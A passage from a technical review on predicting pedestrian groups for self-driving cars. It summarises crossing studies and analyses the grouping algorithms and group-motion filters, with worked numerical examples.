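Pairs were 17% slower than lone pedestrians on average. In each pair, one member decided to cross first, and the other followed about 0.7 s later. At the speed in the table, a person alone would cross a 3.5 m lane in 2.6 s. A pair would take 3.1 s, and if the second person starts from the same distance but 0.7 s later, someone is in the lane for 3.8 s. A predictor that gave both members the speed of a lone pedestrian would predict that the lane clears sooner than it does.

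Gorrini and colleagues also measured the safety gap, which is how long the approaching car would take to reach the pedestrian if it kept its speed. People alone accepted an average gap of 4.0 s, leaders 4.4 s and followers 4.2 s. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only 27 people alone and 11 leaders, and standard deviations of about 2.5 s, the difference between those two groups' averages is uncertain by nearly two seconds either way. The study therefore provides no evidence that pairs take bigger or smaller risks, but a difference of a second or more is still possible.

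The followers seem to have judged the traffic partly for themselves. They spent about as long assessing it as the leaders did, which Gorrini and colleagues take as a sign that they weren't simply copying. If so, a follower might sometimes refuse a gap that the leader has accepted.

### Staying together or splitting in front of a car

Wang, Worrall and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, studied how groups respond to an approaching vehicle in shared space, meaning a street or square without kerbs, markings or signals to separate people from vehicles. They analysed 5.6 hours of video from a small, human-driven electric vehicle that travelled around a Sydney university campus at about 2 m/s, once a week over 14 months.

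In 304 interactions, companions usually moved the same way, for instance all to one side. In only two cases, people took a path that separated them from their friends. In 25 interactions, someone warned a companion who hadn't noticed the vehicle. This matters for prediction because a person looking the other way may still move if a friend has seen the car.

People in groups were also more likely to make way for the vehicle, while people alone were more likely to stop and let it pass. Of the 40 interactions in which pedestrians standing near the vehicle made way for it, 27 involved groups, compared with about 15 expected by chance.

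Wang and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could treat a group as a single unit. Their results support this for a slow vehicle on a calm campus, where people had time to coordinate, but don't establish how often a group splits in front of a car at 36 km/h. The researchers may also have missed some splits, because they recorded an interaction when a person, or several people acting as one, reacted to the vehicle.

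Ahmed and colleagues built a simulation that allows both outcomes. They extended the social force model with one force that keeps companions in each other's view and another that pulls them towards the centre of the group. When a group meets a car, the simulation selects a leader, such as the member closest to the car, and sets up a simple game between the leader and the driver. The driver can continue or slow down, and the leader can do either or walk round behind the car. Both score −100 if both continue and −50 if both stop. The simulation adjusts the other scores for factors such as courtesy and the car's speed.

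Suppose five people are about to cross and the outcome of the game is that the car gives way. If the group stays together, the car waits until all five have crossed. If it splits, the part with the leader crosses first and waits on the other side. The rest may follow, walk round the car, or let it pass and cross afterwards. The driver therefore can't assume that the first two or three people are the whole group, or that the others will keep coming.

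In the simulation, groups of three or more split at random, and larger groups are more likely to split. Ahmed and colleagues left calibrating this probability for later work. They compared the simulation with 20 recorded encounters in a shared space in Hamburg. Adding groups reduced the average difference between simulated and real paths by 24% for pedestrians but increased it by 6% for cars. They had no recording to compare with their example of a group that splits, so that part of the model is still a hypothesis.

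### Strangers waiting at the kerb

Strangers influence each other too. *Collective behavior in road crossing pedestrians* (Faria, Krause and Krause, 2010) found that when someone crossed, the people standing next to them tended to cross before others did.

The presence of other people can also discourage crossing. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed crossings with traffic lights in France and Japan. Pedestrians crossed on red in 41.9% of cases in Strasbourg and 2.1% in Nagoya. In their earlier study of pedestrians with nobody close by, the rates were 67% in France and 6.9% in Japan. Both countries had lower rates in the 2017 study, though the two studies may differ in other ways. When someone did cross on red, twice as many people followed in Strasbourg as in Nagoya.

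Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, tested the effect of bystanders with a self-driving car in virtual reality. Fifteen people in Spain and fifteen in Australia stood at a simulated crossing with their backs to the road. They turned round when the car was 30 m away and crossed when they thought it was safe. The car braked in one of three ways, starting from the same point each time:

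- from 18 km/h at 1.8 m/s², stopping before the crossing
- from 30 km/h at 5 m/s², also stopping before the crossing
- from 30 km/h at 1.8 m/s², which is too gentle to stop in time

In the third case the car is still doing about 24 km/h at the point where it stops in the other two.

Four virtual pedestrians waited on both sides of the road. In the cautious version, they crossed one second after the car had stopped. In the intermediate version, they stepped out when the car had covered 90% of its braking distance. In the daring version, they stepped out when the car was still 25 m away and had not begun to brake. The researchers measured how far away the car was when the participant entered its lane.

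When the car braked gently from 18 km/h, participants in Spain and Australia stepped out earlier if the virtual pedestrians were daring. The Spanish participants also did this when the car braked hard, and even when it failed to stop, but the Australians didn't. Participants in both countries generally felt safer next to cautious pedestrians, so some of the Spanish participants may have followed the daring ones without feeling safe.

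This is evidence that strangers' decisions are linked, and that the strength of the link depends on the car and on the people. But each national sample was small, and the researchers made dozens of comparisons at a 90% confidence level, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also left the practice runs without virtual pedestrians out of the analysis, so the experiment compares how people behave around daring and cautious virtual pedestrians, but not with how they behave alone. Some work on automated cars doesn't study groups at all. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality study of displays that show pedestrians what a car is doing, tested only single pedestrians and lists this as a limitation.

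In *Social Influence in Pedestrians' Road Crossing Behavior*, Chaurand and Dang (2023) paired participants in a simulator with a planted partner who had the opposite attitude to risk. Participants shifted towards their partner's crossing frequency, so cautious people crossed more often and daring people less often.

Friends have an additional reason to act together. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles*, participants said they would wait longer with friends so they wouldn't end up on opposite sides of the road. They also felt safer crossing in a larger group because drivers could see it more easily. Human drivers yield more often to three or more people than to one, according to *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018). Recordings of groups crossing in front of human drivers may therefore overstate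 how readily the same groups would step out in front of a car they don't expect to yield.

### Cyclists and queues of cars

None of these studies examines whether cyclists who ride together stop, turn or overtake as a group. Pelé and colleagues excluded crossings that included cyclists, and the simulation by Ahmed and colleagues has no cyclists. The results for pedestrians may not apply to cyclists, because a cyclist can't stop and wait for a friend in the middle of a lane as easily as a pedestrian can on a pavement.

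These studies' only evidence on queues of cars is a rule in that simulation. Ahmed and colleagues cite observations that drivers in shared spaces follow the car in front even without marked lanes. If the first car brakes suddenly for a pedestrian, the one behind has to brake too. This links the cars' speeds but not their destinations. The second car may go straight on when the first turns left, whereas two friends who reach a junction will probably go the same way.

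### How linked decisions change the risk

Suppose four pedestrians are standing at a kerb, and a predictor gives each of them a 0.3 probability of stepping out before the car arrives. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody steps out is

$$0.7^4 = 0.24$$

Suppose four pedestrians might step into the road in front of a car, each with a probability of 0.30. If they decide independently, the probability that the car has to deal with at least one person in the road is 0.76. If they decide as one, that probability falls to 0.30, and the probability that nobody steps out is 0.70. The individual forecasts and the average number of people who step out, 1.2, are the same in both cases.

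Real people are probably somewhere in between. A simple way to represent this is to assume that the four decide as one with probability $c$, and independently otherwise. If $p$ is each person's probability of stepping out, then once one of them has done so, the probability for each of the others becomes

$$\frac{c\,p + (1-c)\,p^2}{p} = c + (1-c)\,p$$

With $p$ = 0.3, the results for three values of $c$ are:

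| | Independent ($c$ = 0) | Partly linked ($c$ = 0.5) | As one ($c$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps out | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| At least one steps out | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| All four step out | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Each of the others, after one has stepped out | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The last row shows why the forecast for the rest of the group should change when one person steps out. If the decisions are independent, the first person's step is no evidence of what the other three will do. If the decisions are even partly linked, each of the other three is now more likely to cross than to wait. The car has little time to use this information. In Milan, the second member of a pair followed the first after about 0.7 s, and a car at 10 m/s travels 7 m in that time.

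None of the studies above estimates $c$. It is probably higher for friends than for strangers, and the virtual-reality results suggest that it also varies with the country and how the car brakes.

A wrong estimate of how closely pedestrians' decisions are linked can make the car too cautious or not cautious enough. Suppose each of four pedestrians has a 0.30 probability of stepping into the road. If they are friends who will act as one but the predictor treats them as independent, it overstates the risk while they are all waiting, putting the probability that anyone steps out at 0.76 instead of 0.30. After the first friend steps out, it understates the risk, because it still gives a 0.34 probability that the other three will stay on the pavement. If they are strangers who decide independently but the predictor treats them as one group, it puts the probability that anyone steps out at 0.30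 instead of 0.76, and the car may not slow down in time.

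## Deciding who belongs to which group

A self-driving car's software has to sort road users into groups using the positions, velocities and classes that its tracker provides. The designer chooses which of these features to compare, how to turn the comparison into a number, which algorithm builds groups from the numbers, and when to run it again. A bad choice in any of these can put a stranger into a group or leave a companion out.

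### Which features to compare

*Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments* (Wang, Mavrogiannis and Steinfeld, 2021) presents G-MPC, a system that steers a robot among pedestrians. The paper defines a group as people who are close together and move in a similar way. This definition doesn't distinguish friends from strangers, so software can apply it using only position, heading and speed.

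Heading is unreliable for people who are standing still. G-MPC calculates it from the change in position between time steps. If the tracked position of a motionless pedestrian jumps by 2 cm in a tenth of a second, that person seems to be moving at 0.2 m/s in a random direction. Two friends waiting at a kerb could appear to be walking away from each other.

*Graph-SIM* (2020), which describes a system for predicting pedestrians' actions in traffic, first separates moving road users from stationary ones. Pedestrians count as moving above 0.2 m/s, and vehicles and bicycles above 2 m/s. The system groups stationary pedestrians by location only, because people who stand together face in all directions. It splits groups of moving pedestrians further, by whether they face the same way and whether they are approaching each other. It also groups each class of road user separately, so a pedestrian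 walking beside a slow car can't join the car's group. The drawback of separating moving and stationary pedestrians is that someone who stops to tie a shoelace while their friends walk on drops out of the group.

Intent would be a very useful feature for grouping, since two people walking side by side may part at the next corner. But the car has to infer intent, and errors in that inference carry over into the groups.

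### DBSCAN

G-MPC forms its groups with DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise), which needs a rule for who counts as a neighbour and a minimum number of neighbours. *The effect of social groups on the dynamics of bi-directional pedestrian flow* (2019) gives the standard terms. A point is "core" if it has at least the minimum number of neighbours, "border" if it has fewer but is next to a core point, and "noise" otherwise. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Estimating Scenario Generalization in Crowd Motion Prediction* (2022) explains that DBSCAN grows a cluster by adding core points until it can reach no more, then adds the border points around them. Unlike K-means, another common algorithm, DBSCAN doesn't require the designer to set the number of groups in advance.

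In G-MPC, the neighbour rule has limits on distance, heading and speed. For pedestrians $i$ and $j$ with positions $s$, headings $\theta$ and speeds $v$, it amounts to

$$\lVert s_i - s_j \rVert \le \epsilon_s, \qquad |\theta_i - \theta_j| \le \epsilon_\theta, \qquad |v_i - v_j| \le \epsilon_v$$

Suppose the limits are 1.5 m, 30° and 0.3 m/s, and one neighbour is enough to start a group. Five pedestrians are on the same pavement:

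| Pedestrian | Position (m) | Heading | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 90° | 1.2 m/s |
| B | (0.8, 0) | 92° | 1.2 m/s |
| C | (1.4, 0) | 270° | 1.3 m/s |
| D | (2.0, 0.3) | 88° | 1.3 m/s |
| E | (0.8, −1.0) | 90° | 2.5 m/s |

With the distance limit alone, all five form one group. The heading limit removes C, who is walking the other way, and the speed limit removes E, who is jogging past. That leaves A, B and D. A and D are 2.0 m apart, which is over the limit, but they are in the same group because both are neighbours of B.

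Such chains can become long. If twelve people wait 1 m apart along a kerb, DBSCAN with these limits puts them all in one group 11 m wide, although the people at the ends may be strangers. A shorter distance limit would break the chain, but it would also split up friends who stand slightly farther apart. Requiring more neighbours would remove some chains along with every pair, and pairs are the most common groups of companions.

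The right limits for grouping pedestrians depend on the place. *Vulnerable Road User Clustering for Collective Perception Messages* (2024) applies a version of DBSCAN to pedestrians recorded near vehicles at Dalian University of Technology. Experts set its limits by hand to suit how densely people walked there and how they moved. In 27% of instances, a pedestrian belonged to no cluster.

Other methods also have trouble with small groups. *CoMoGCN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) first used coherent filtering, which looks for people who remain neighbours over several frames and whose velocities are correlated. This worked in dense crowds but missed small groups in sparse ones, so the researchers clustered the people it had left out using DBSCAN, with direction of movement as one of the inputs.

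### James and Bakolas's control cost

James and Bakolas replace separate limits on heading and speed with a single number, the effort one road user would need to reach another's position and velocity within a time $T$. Road users with similar positions and velocities should need little effort, so a low number is meant to identify those likely to belong to the same group.

They define the effort as the squared acceleration $u$, added up over time:

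$$\min_u \int_0^T \lVert u(t) \rVert^2 \, dt$$

Road user $i$ starts at its own position $p_i$ and velocity $v_i$ and must finish at $p_j$ and $v_j$, the current position and velocity of road user $j$. Everyone can accelerate in any direction, so the calculation lets a car slide sideways. The cheapest acceleration changes at a constant rate, $u(t) = a + bt$, with

$$b = \frac{12(p_i - p_j) + 6T(v_i + v_j)}{T^3}, \qquad a = -\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{bT^2}{2} + v_i - v_j\right)$$

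and the cost is

$$V_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(T\lVert a \rVert^2 + T^2\, a \cdot b + \frac{T^3}{3}\lVert b \rVert^2\right)$$

The second formula in the paper has $a$ instead of $b$ inside the bracket. This must be a misprint, because only the version above gives the required final velocity. The original definition of effort lacks the factor of ½ in the cost, but this doesn't affect which neighbour has the lowest cost.

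James and Bakolas don't work through an example with numbers. The calculation below applies their formula to a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s along the x-axis, with a horizon of 2 s. A companion is 1 m to the side and walking the same way at the same speed. Then $b = (3.9, -1.5)$, $a = (-3.9, 1.5)$, and both have a squared length of 17.46, so

$$V_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2 \times 17.46 - 4 \times 17.46 + \tfrac{8}{3} \times 17.46\right) = 5.82$$

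Now replace the companion with a stranger at the same spot who is walking the opposite way at 1.3 m/s. This gives $b = (0, -1.5)$ and $a = (-1.3, 1.5)$, and

$$V_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2 \times 3.94 - 4 \times 2.25 + \tfrac{8}{3} \times 2.25\right) = 2.44$$

The stranger's cost is less than half the companion's, so the formula picks the wrong person. This happens because the target is the neighbour's current position, but the pedestrian is given two seconds to reach it. To be at the companion's current position after two seconds and still be walking forwards, the pedestrian has to brake, walk backwards and then speed up again, whereas matching the stranger only requires stepping across and turning round.

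Changing the speed $v$ or the horizon $T$ doesn't help. For a neighbour level with the pedestrian and a distance $d$ to the side, the cost is $6v^2/T + 6d^2/T^3$ if they walk the same way and $2v^2/T + 6d^2/T^3$ if they walk in opposite directions, so a stranger walking the opposite way always has the lower cost.

The problem disappears if the pedestrian aims for where the neighbour will be after two seconds at constant velocity. This moves the target 2.6 m forward for the companion and 2.6 m back for the stranger.

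| Neighbour 1 m to the side | Cost with current position | Cost with future position |
|---|---|---|
| Companion, same direction | 5.82 | 0.75 |
| Stranger, opposite direction | 2.44 | 7.51 |

*DTAA* (2024), which describes a robot navigation system, uses future positions more simply. It assumes that people move at constant velocity, and groups those who are within twice a safety margin of each other at both the start and the end of the forecast. In the example, the companions would still be 1 m apart after two seconds, while the stranger would be 5.3 m away.

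James and Bakolas's figures do show groups moving in the same direction. In one, two road users travelling the same way along a road form a group, and another close by but going the opposite way is left out. The printed formula can produce this result when one group member is ahead of the other. A neighbour directly ahead at a distance of $vT$ and moving at the same velocity has a cost of zero, because the road user behind will reach that spot without accelerating. For two cars at 10 m/s and a horizon of 2 s, that distance is 20 m. Anywhere more than a third of that distance ahead, a neighbour going the same way has a lower cost than one going the opposite way. The software behind the figures may also differ from the printed formula. As printed, the formula suits a queue of cars better than companions walking side by side.

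### The cost of reaching a goal

James and Bakolas want group members to have goals that are close together, so they add a second cost. $V_2$ is the effort that road user $i$ needs to reach its own goal $g_i$, and the total is

$$V = \lambda_1 V_1(i, j) + \lambda_2 V_2(i, g_i)$$

with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that the designer chooses. But $V_2$ doesn't depend on the neighbour $j$, so it adds the same amount to every neighbour's cost. If $V_2$ is 3 and both weights are 0.5, the companion's total is 4.41 and the stranger's is 2.72, and the stranger still comes first. A large $V_2$ could put every neighbour above a cost limit, so a pedestrian whose goal takes a lot of effort to reach would be harder to group with anyone. To find people who are going to the same place, the formula would have to compare $i$'s goal with $j$'s.

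The method also requires everyone's goal as an input. Simulations on recorded data can take these goals from the recording, which shows where each person went, but a car on the road would first have to predict them.

### Merging, splitting and re-forming

James and Bakolas build groups from the bottom up, starting with each road user alone. Their algorithm finds each one's lowest-cost neighbour and pairs the two if they are within a distance limit. It then tries to merge the pairs into larger groups.

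To decide whether to merge two groups, the algorithm takes the two members who are farthest apart, one from each group, and calculates the cost between them. If this cost is below a limit, the algorithm measures how far each person is from the nearest member of the other group. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance, and if it is also within its limit, the groups merge. For example, suppose four friends stand in a row, 0.8 m apart, and the algorithm has paired them off from the left. The farthest members of the two pairs are 2.4 m apart, and the Hausdorff distance is 1.6 m.

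The farthest-member test prevents the long chains that DBSCAN can produce. It also works as intended for people standing still, because their current and future positions are the same. With a horizon of 2 s and no goal cost, two stationary people a distance $d$ apart have a cost of $0.75d^2$. With a cost limit of 5, two people more than 2.6 m apart can't be in the same group, so the twelve people along the kerb would form groups of at most three. But because they are evenly spaced, the breaks between groups would depend on small differences in position and could move at the next measurement.

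James and Bakolas compared their method with a version of DBSCAN that uses distance alone, so their comparison can't show whether the control cost works better than simple limits on heading and speed, such as those in G-MPC. Their method also has several settings, including the horizon, the two weights and the limits on cost and distance.

The algorithm regroups everyone from scratch after each forecast and each new measurement. The new number of groups doesn't depend on the old one, so groups can split and re-form without any special rule. In one Argoverse 2 example, a road user is first grouped with a neighbour, then passes that neighbour and joins a group with someone further along. The centre of its group shifts towards the first companion and then towards the second, although the road user travels in a straight line. The three were close together at similar speeds for part of the recording,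 but nothing in the example suggests that they had a common plan.

Missing measurements can also break up a group. The algorithm deletes a road user when no measurement matches it, although James and Bakolas point out that another road user may be hiding it or a sensor may have failed. A child who walks behind a parked van would disappear from the family's group while still walking with them.

### GP-Graph and learned limits

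A designer has to set the limits for all of these methods. In *Learning Pedestrian Group Representations for Multi-modal Trajectory Prediction*, Bae, Park and Jeon (2022) instead train a neural network to learn the limit. Their system, GP-Graph, can be added to existing pedestrian predictors. A learned layer turns each person's last 3.2 s of motion into features, and the system measures the distance $D_{ij}$ between the features of every two people. Two people count as a pair if $D_{ij}$ is no more than the learned limit $\pi$. The system then combines all pairs that share a member, so it can form chains as DBSCAN does.

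Training this kind of system is awkward, because group membership changes in jumps. A small change in $\pi$ usually has no effect, and then at some point it suddenly puts two people together, so the network gets no signal about which way to adjust the limit. Bae and colleagues use the yes-or-no groups to make the forecast, but replace them with a smooth probability when they correct the network afterwards:

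$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left((D_{ij} - \pi)/\tau\right)}$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.1. If the limit $\pi$ is 1, two people at a feature distance of 0.9 have a 0.73 probability of being in the same group, and at 1.1 the probability is 0.27. Because the probability changes smoothly with distance, training can adjust the features or the limit gradually.

GP-Graph learns whichever groups help it forecast, so it doesn't need labels for who is with whom. Bae and colleagues checked these groups against hand labels for two recordings, one filmed at the Swiss university ETH and the other outside a hotel. In each recording, about 92% of the pairs GP-Graph put together were correct, but it found only 82% of the labelled pairs at ETH and 80% at the hotel. When they added the labels to the training, it found 93% of the labelled pairs at the hotel, and the share of its pairs that were correct fell by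 one percentage point.

Some of the missing links occurred when a person was joining a group or when a group split to go around someone. Bae and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because people who are temporarily apart are easier to forecast separately. That is reasonable for predicting each person's path, but predicting which gaps will stay open also requires accounting for the fact that the two halves of a family are likely to come back together.

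### GPCC's fixed limit

Zou, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Who Walks With You Matters*, use a simpler rule in their predictor, GPCC. A neighbour belongs to a pedestrian's group if the distances between the two, added up over eight frames taken 0.4 s apart, total 20 m or less, an average of 2.5 m per frame. They designed the rule for pedestrians and suggest that cars on a road may not form such groups.

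Using several frames should prevent the software from grouping people who are close only for an instant, but a limit of 20 m on the total distance still lets some of them through. Suppose two strangers walking at 1.3 m/s in opposite directions pass each other 1 m apart, halfway through the eight frames. Their distances in the first four frames are 3.77, 2.79, 1.85 and 1.13 m, and the last four are the same in reverse. The total is 19.1 m, so they count as a group. Two friends at opposite ends of a row of four may not. In Toulouse, such a row was about 2.6 m wide, which gives a total of 20.8 m, so the friends don't count as members of each other's group. A lower limit would exclude the strangers, but it would also exclude more friends.

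The researchers later found both kinds of error when they added artificial neighbours to recorded scenes. GPCC sometimes grouped a pedestrian with someone who passed by and then walked off in another direction. It also left out neighbours who walked alongside at a plausible distance for a companion.

### Socialality and limits for each person

The same team later published a successor. In *Socialality*, as Zou, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Socialality Anchors*, call the new predictor, each person has their own limits. A small network looks at the person's recent path and a short forecast of where they will go next, and produces two numbers between −1 and 1. The first, $\tau^a_i$, controls how far away a group member can be. The second, $\tau^b_i$, controls how much their speed can differ. A neighbour $j$ belongs to $i$'s group if

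$$\max_t d_{ij}(t) < (1 + \tau^a_i)\, P_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left| \frac{P_j}{P_i} - 1 \right| < |\tau^b_i|$$

where $d_{ij}(t)$ is the distance between them at time $t$, and $P$ is the straight-line distance from where a person starts to where they finish in this time window.

Suppose a pedestrian covers 4 m, with $\tau^a$ = −0.5 and $\tau^b$ = 0.2. Members of their group must stay within 2 m of them throughout and cover between 3.2 and 4.8 m. Someone walking past in the opposite direction can meet the speed condition, because it compares only the distances covered, so the distance condition usually has to exclude them. If both people cover 4 m and pass 1 m apart in the middle of the window, they are 4.1 m apart at the start and end, well over the 2 m limit. But with $\tau^a$ = 0.1, the limit would be 4.4 m and the stranger would count as a group member.

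The distance limit also shrinks as a person slows down. Zou and colleagues consider this realistic, because people who walk slowly together tend to stay close. However, the limit is always less than twice the distance the person covers, so it is less than 40 cm for someone who moves 20 cm and zero for someone standing still. The formula therefore assigns no companions to a pedestrian waiting at a kerb with three friends. In one of the published examples, Socialality correctly leaves a passer-by out of the group of a man waiting outside a shop, but the formula would have left out his wife too.

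Membership can also be one-sided. Suppose a father's distance limit is 2 m and his child's is 1.2 m. If they walk 1.5 m apart at similar speeds, the child belongs to the father's group, but the father doesn't belong to the child's. This is fine when the software uses the group only as extra information for forecasting one person's motion. To forecast the family as one unit, it would need another rule to decide whether they are together. The clustering method for the Dalian recordings has such a rule. It keeps a cluster only if it finds the same members whichever person it starts from.

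Zou and colleagues show several cases where Socialality does better than GPCC. In one, five people walk in a V shape. GPCC finds only the nearest companion of the person it is forecasting, while Socialality finds all four. But these are selected examples, and the paper doesn't compare the groups with hand labels across a whole recording as Bae and colleagues did, so the new rule's error rate is unknown.

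Under the printed formula, setting $\tau^b$ to zero should leave every group empty, because no difference in speed can be smaller than zero. When Zou and colleagues tried this, the average forecast error on five pedestrian scenes changed by no more than about 1 cm. Either the software doesn't follow the formula exactly, or correct groups matter less to the forecast than the designers assumed.

### Groups that change from moment to moment

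Assigned group membership can be unstable. In a clip of about 15 s from one of the ETH/UCY recordings, a mother, father and child cross the road from a Zara shop. Zou and colleagues looked at who GPCC assigned to the child's group at six moments. At the first, the group consisted of the child, the father and a stranger in a long red dress. At the next three, it was the actual family. At the last two, the mother had begun to walk more slowly and GPCC dropped her.

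Including the stranger is understandable, since several people were close together and the mother was only the child's third-nearest neighbour. Zou and colleagues note that a person who saw only the coordinates couldn't have identified the family either. Leaving out the mother is more serious for a car because she was still following the other two, and a follower may step into the road after the rest of the group has crossed.

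Changing the time window can change who is grouped together. Zou and colleagues tested Socialality on two people walking together, using five different combinations of observed and predicted steps that each totalled eight. It failed to identify them as companions with eight observed steps, with eight predicted steps, and with six observed and two predicted. It succeeded with four of each, and with two observed and six predicted. Observed steps can't show that two people are about to separate, and a forecast may wrongly separate people who will stay together.

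Designers can also make membership change less easily. The Dalian method requires people to be in the same cluster for a set share of the time before it accepts them as a group. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic-Group-Aware Networks for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction with Relational Reasoning*, blend each new measure of similarity $A_k$ with the previous blended value $\tilde{A}_{k-1}$:

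$$\tilde{A}_k = \frac{A_k + \alpha \tilde{A}_{k-1}}{1 + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Their system then gives each person groups of preset sizes, made up of the most similar neighbours, so even someone walking alone gets companions. The blending itself would work just as well with a similarity limit.

Suppose that limit is 0.6, $\alpha$ is 1, and two friends have a similarity of 0.9. They pass on either side of a lamp post, and their similarity drops to 0.4 for one step. The blended value is 0.65, so the software keeps them in one group. If they have really parted and the similarity stays at 0.4, the blended value falls to 0.53 at the next step and the group splits. The software therefore recognises the split one step late. If each step lasts 0.4 s, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 4 m in that time.

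These errors may matter less in some uses than in others. Wang and Steinfeld (2026), in *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation*, report that the accuracy of group predictions only marginally affects how well a robot navigates through a crowd. They therefore represent a group by its visible edge, which doesn't require the robot to track every member. A robot that only needs to go round a cluster of people can manage without knowing exactly who is in it, but who is with whom matters to a car approaching a crossing, because the car has to predict whether the people still at the kerb will follow the ones already in the road.

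## Predicting a group's motion and marking the regions to avoid

After sorting road users into groups, a car's software has to forecast where each group will be and turn the forecast into regions for the planner to avoid. The simplest forecast reduces a group to its average position and how widely its members are spread around it. Other methods draw an outline around the group and predict how the outline will move.

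### The James-Bakolas filter

James and Bakolas describe a group of $m$ road users by the mean and covariance of their states. Each state $x_i$ has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top$$

A road user on its own has no spread, so the designer sets a small covariance for it by hand.

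The motion model resembles the social force model. Each road user at position $p$ with velocity $v$ accelerates towards a goal $g$, while a force $F$ pushes it away from others nearby:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = k_p\,(g - p) - k_v\,v + F$$

A group follows the same equation, using its mean position and its own goal. In this model, everyone slows down as they approach their goal and stops there. If $k_p$ is 0.2 and $k_v$ is 1.2, for example, a pedestrian tends towards a speed of about 1.3 m/s when the goal is 8 m away, but only 0.7 m/s when it is 4 m away. If the goal is on the far kerb, the model would predict that people stay in the road longer than they really do.

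The repulsion changes nonlinearly with distance, so no simple formula gives the exact covariance of the predicted state. An unscented Kalman filter approximates it using sample points. For a state of four numbers, it uses nine points, placed so that their mean and covariance match those of the original distribution. It moves each point forward with the motion model and calculates a new mean and covariance from the results. When a measurement arrives, the filter corrects the forecast, and the correction is larger if the forecast was uncertain or the measurement is precise.

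James and Bakolas use the group's members as the sample points. The group mean is the first point and has a weight of 0.5. The other eight points share the remaining half, so each has a weight of 0.0625. After moving the points, the filter calculates

$$P = \sum_i W_i\,(\hat{x}_i - \bar{y})(\hat{x}_i - \bar{y})^\top + Q$$

where $W_i$ are the weights, $\hat{x}_i$ the new positions and velocities, $\bar{y}$ their weighted mean, and $Q$ a noise term that allows for errors in the motion model. An advantage of this design is that the software keeps a forecast for every member as well as for the group.

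These weights add up to one only for a group of eight. With four members the total is 0.75 and with twelve it is 1.25, so the software presumably splits the half not given to the mean among however many members there are. Even then, the points no longer match the original covariance. Suppose four people stand at the corners of a 1 m square and walk in the same direction at the same speed. The covariance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.58 m along each side of the square. After one step of the filter it is 0.35 m, although nobody has moved closer together, because half the weight is now on the mean, which adds no spread. The noise term would have to make up the difference.

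James and Bakolas describe the whole scene by combining the groups' distributions in a Gaussian mixture. The weights sum to one across all the groups, whereas in an ordinary predictor's mixture they are the probabilities of one road user's possible futures. At the crossing with seventeen road users, eight equally weighted units would each have a weight of 0.125. If a group of four were certain to be in the car's lane, the mixture would put only 0.125 of its total there. A planner that used this as the chance of meeting someone would badly underestimate that chance. Weighting each group by its size and multiplying by seventeen would give the expected number of people in the lane, which is four.

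### Spread is not uncertainty

James and Bakolas argue that a group's forecast identifies "denser regions of uncertainty" for the planner to avoid, but they didn't connect their method to a planner. Whether the argument holds depends on what the group's covariance measures.

For the four people in a 1 m square, the covariance describes the space they take up reasonably well. For two people 6 m apart, it gives a standard deviation of 4.2 m along the line between them. A bell-shaped distribution is highest at its mean, so the forecast density peaks midway between the two people, where nobody is standing, and is 22% lower at each person's position. Their positions have no spread perpendicular to that line, so only the noise term gives the region any width.

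Most distance limits would put two pedestrians 6 m apart in separate groups, but the same problem occurs with vehicles. The positions of two cars 20 m apart in a queue have a standard deviation of 14 m along the road. A self-driving car waiting to turn out of a side road between them would receive a forecast centred on the gap it needs to enter.

There is also a problem with groups that stand close together. Suppose two friends are 0.5 m apart at a kerb and will either wait together or cross together at 1.2 m/s. After three seconds they will be at the kerb or 3.6 m into the road. In both cases they are still 0.5 m apart, so their covariance is the same and gives no sign that two outcomes are possible. If the group keeps its formation, the variance in a member's future position is the sum of two parts:

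$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = S + U$$

The group's covariance measures $S$, the spread of the members around the centre of the group. The planner also needs $U$, the uncertainty about where the centre will be, but the filter accounts for $U$ only through the noise term $Q$. The formula does not make $Q$ larger for friends deciding whether to cross than for friends walking along a pavement.

Entropy is a more direct measure of uncertainty about intent. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, calculate it for each human-driven vehicle near a self-driving one:

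$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of each possible manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lane. The table applies the formula to the two friends.

| Probability that the friends cross | Spread between them | Standard deviation of their distance into the road after 3 s | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 m | 0 m | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 m | 1.65 m | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 m | 1.80 m | 0.69 |

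The spread stays at 0.35 m while the uncertainty goes from nothing to almost two metres.

Cheng and colleagues average the entropies of nearby vehicles, giving closer ones more weight, and use the result to decide how much error to allow for in the forecast. In training, their system assumes the worst combination of manoeuvres within that margin. They tested it in simulated traffic on roads with two to four lanes. The starting forecast multiplies the drivers' separate probabilities, so it treats their decisions as independent, an assumption that modelling groups is meant to correct.

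Spread can still contain some information about uncertainty. If one friend steps off the kerb and the other stays, their velocities differ and the forecast covariance grows with time. But this happens only after one of them has moved, and a car approaching a crossing may need to start braking before then.

### G-MPC's outlines

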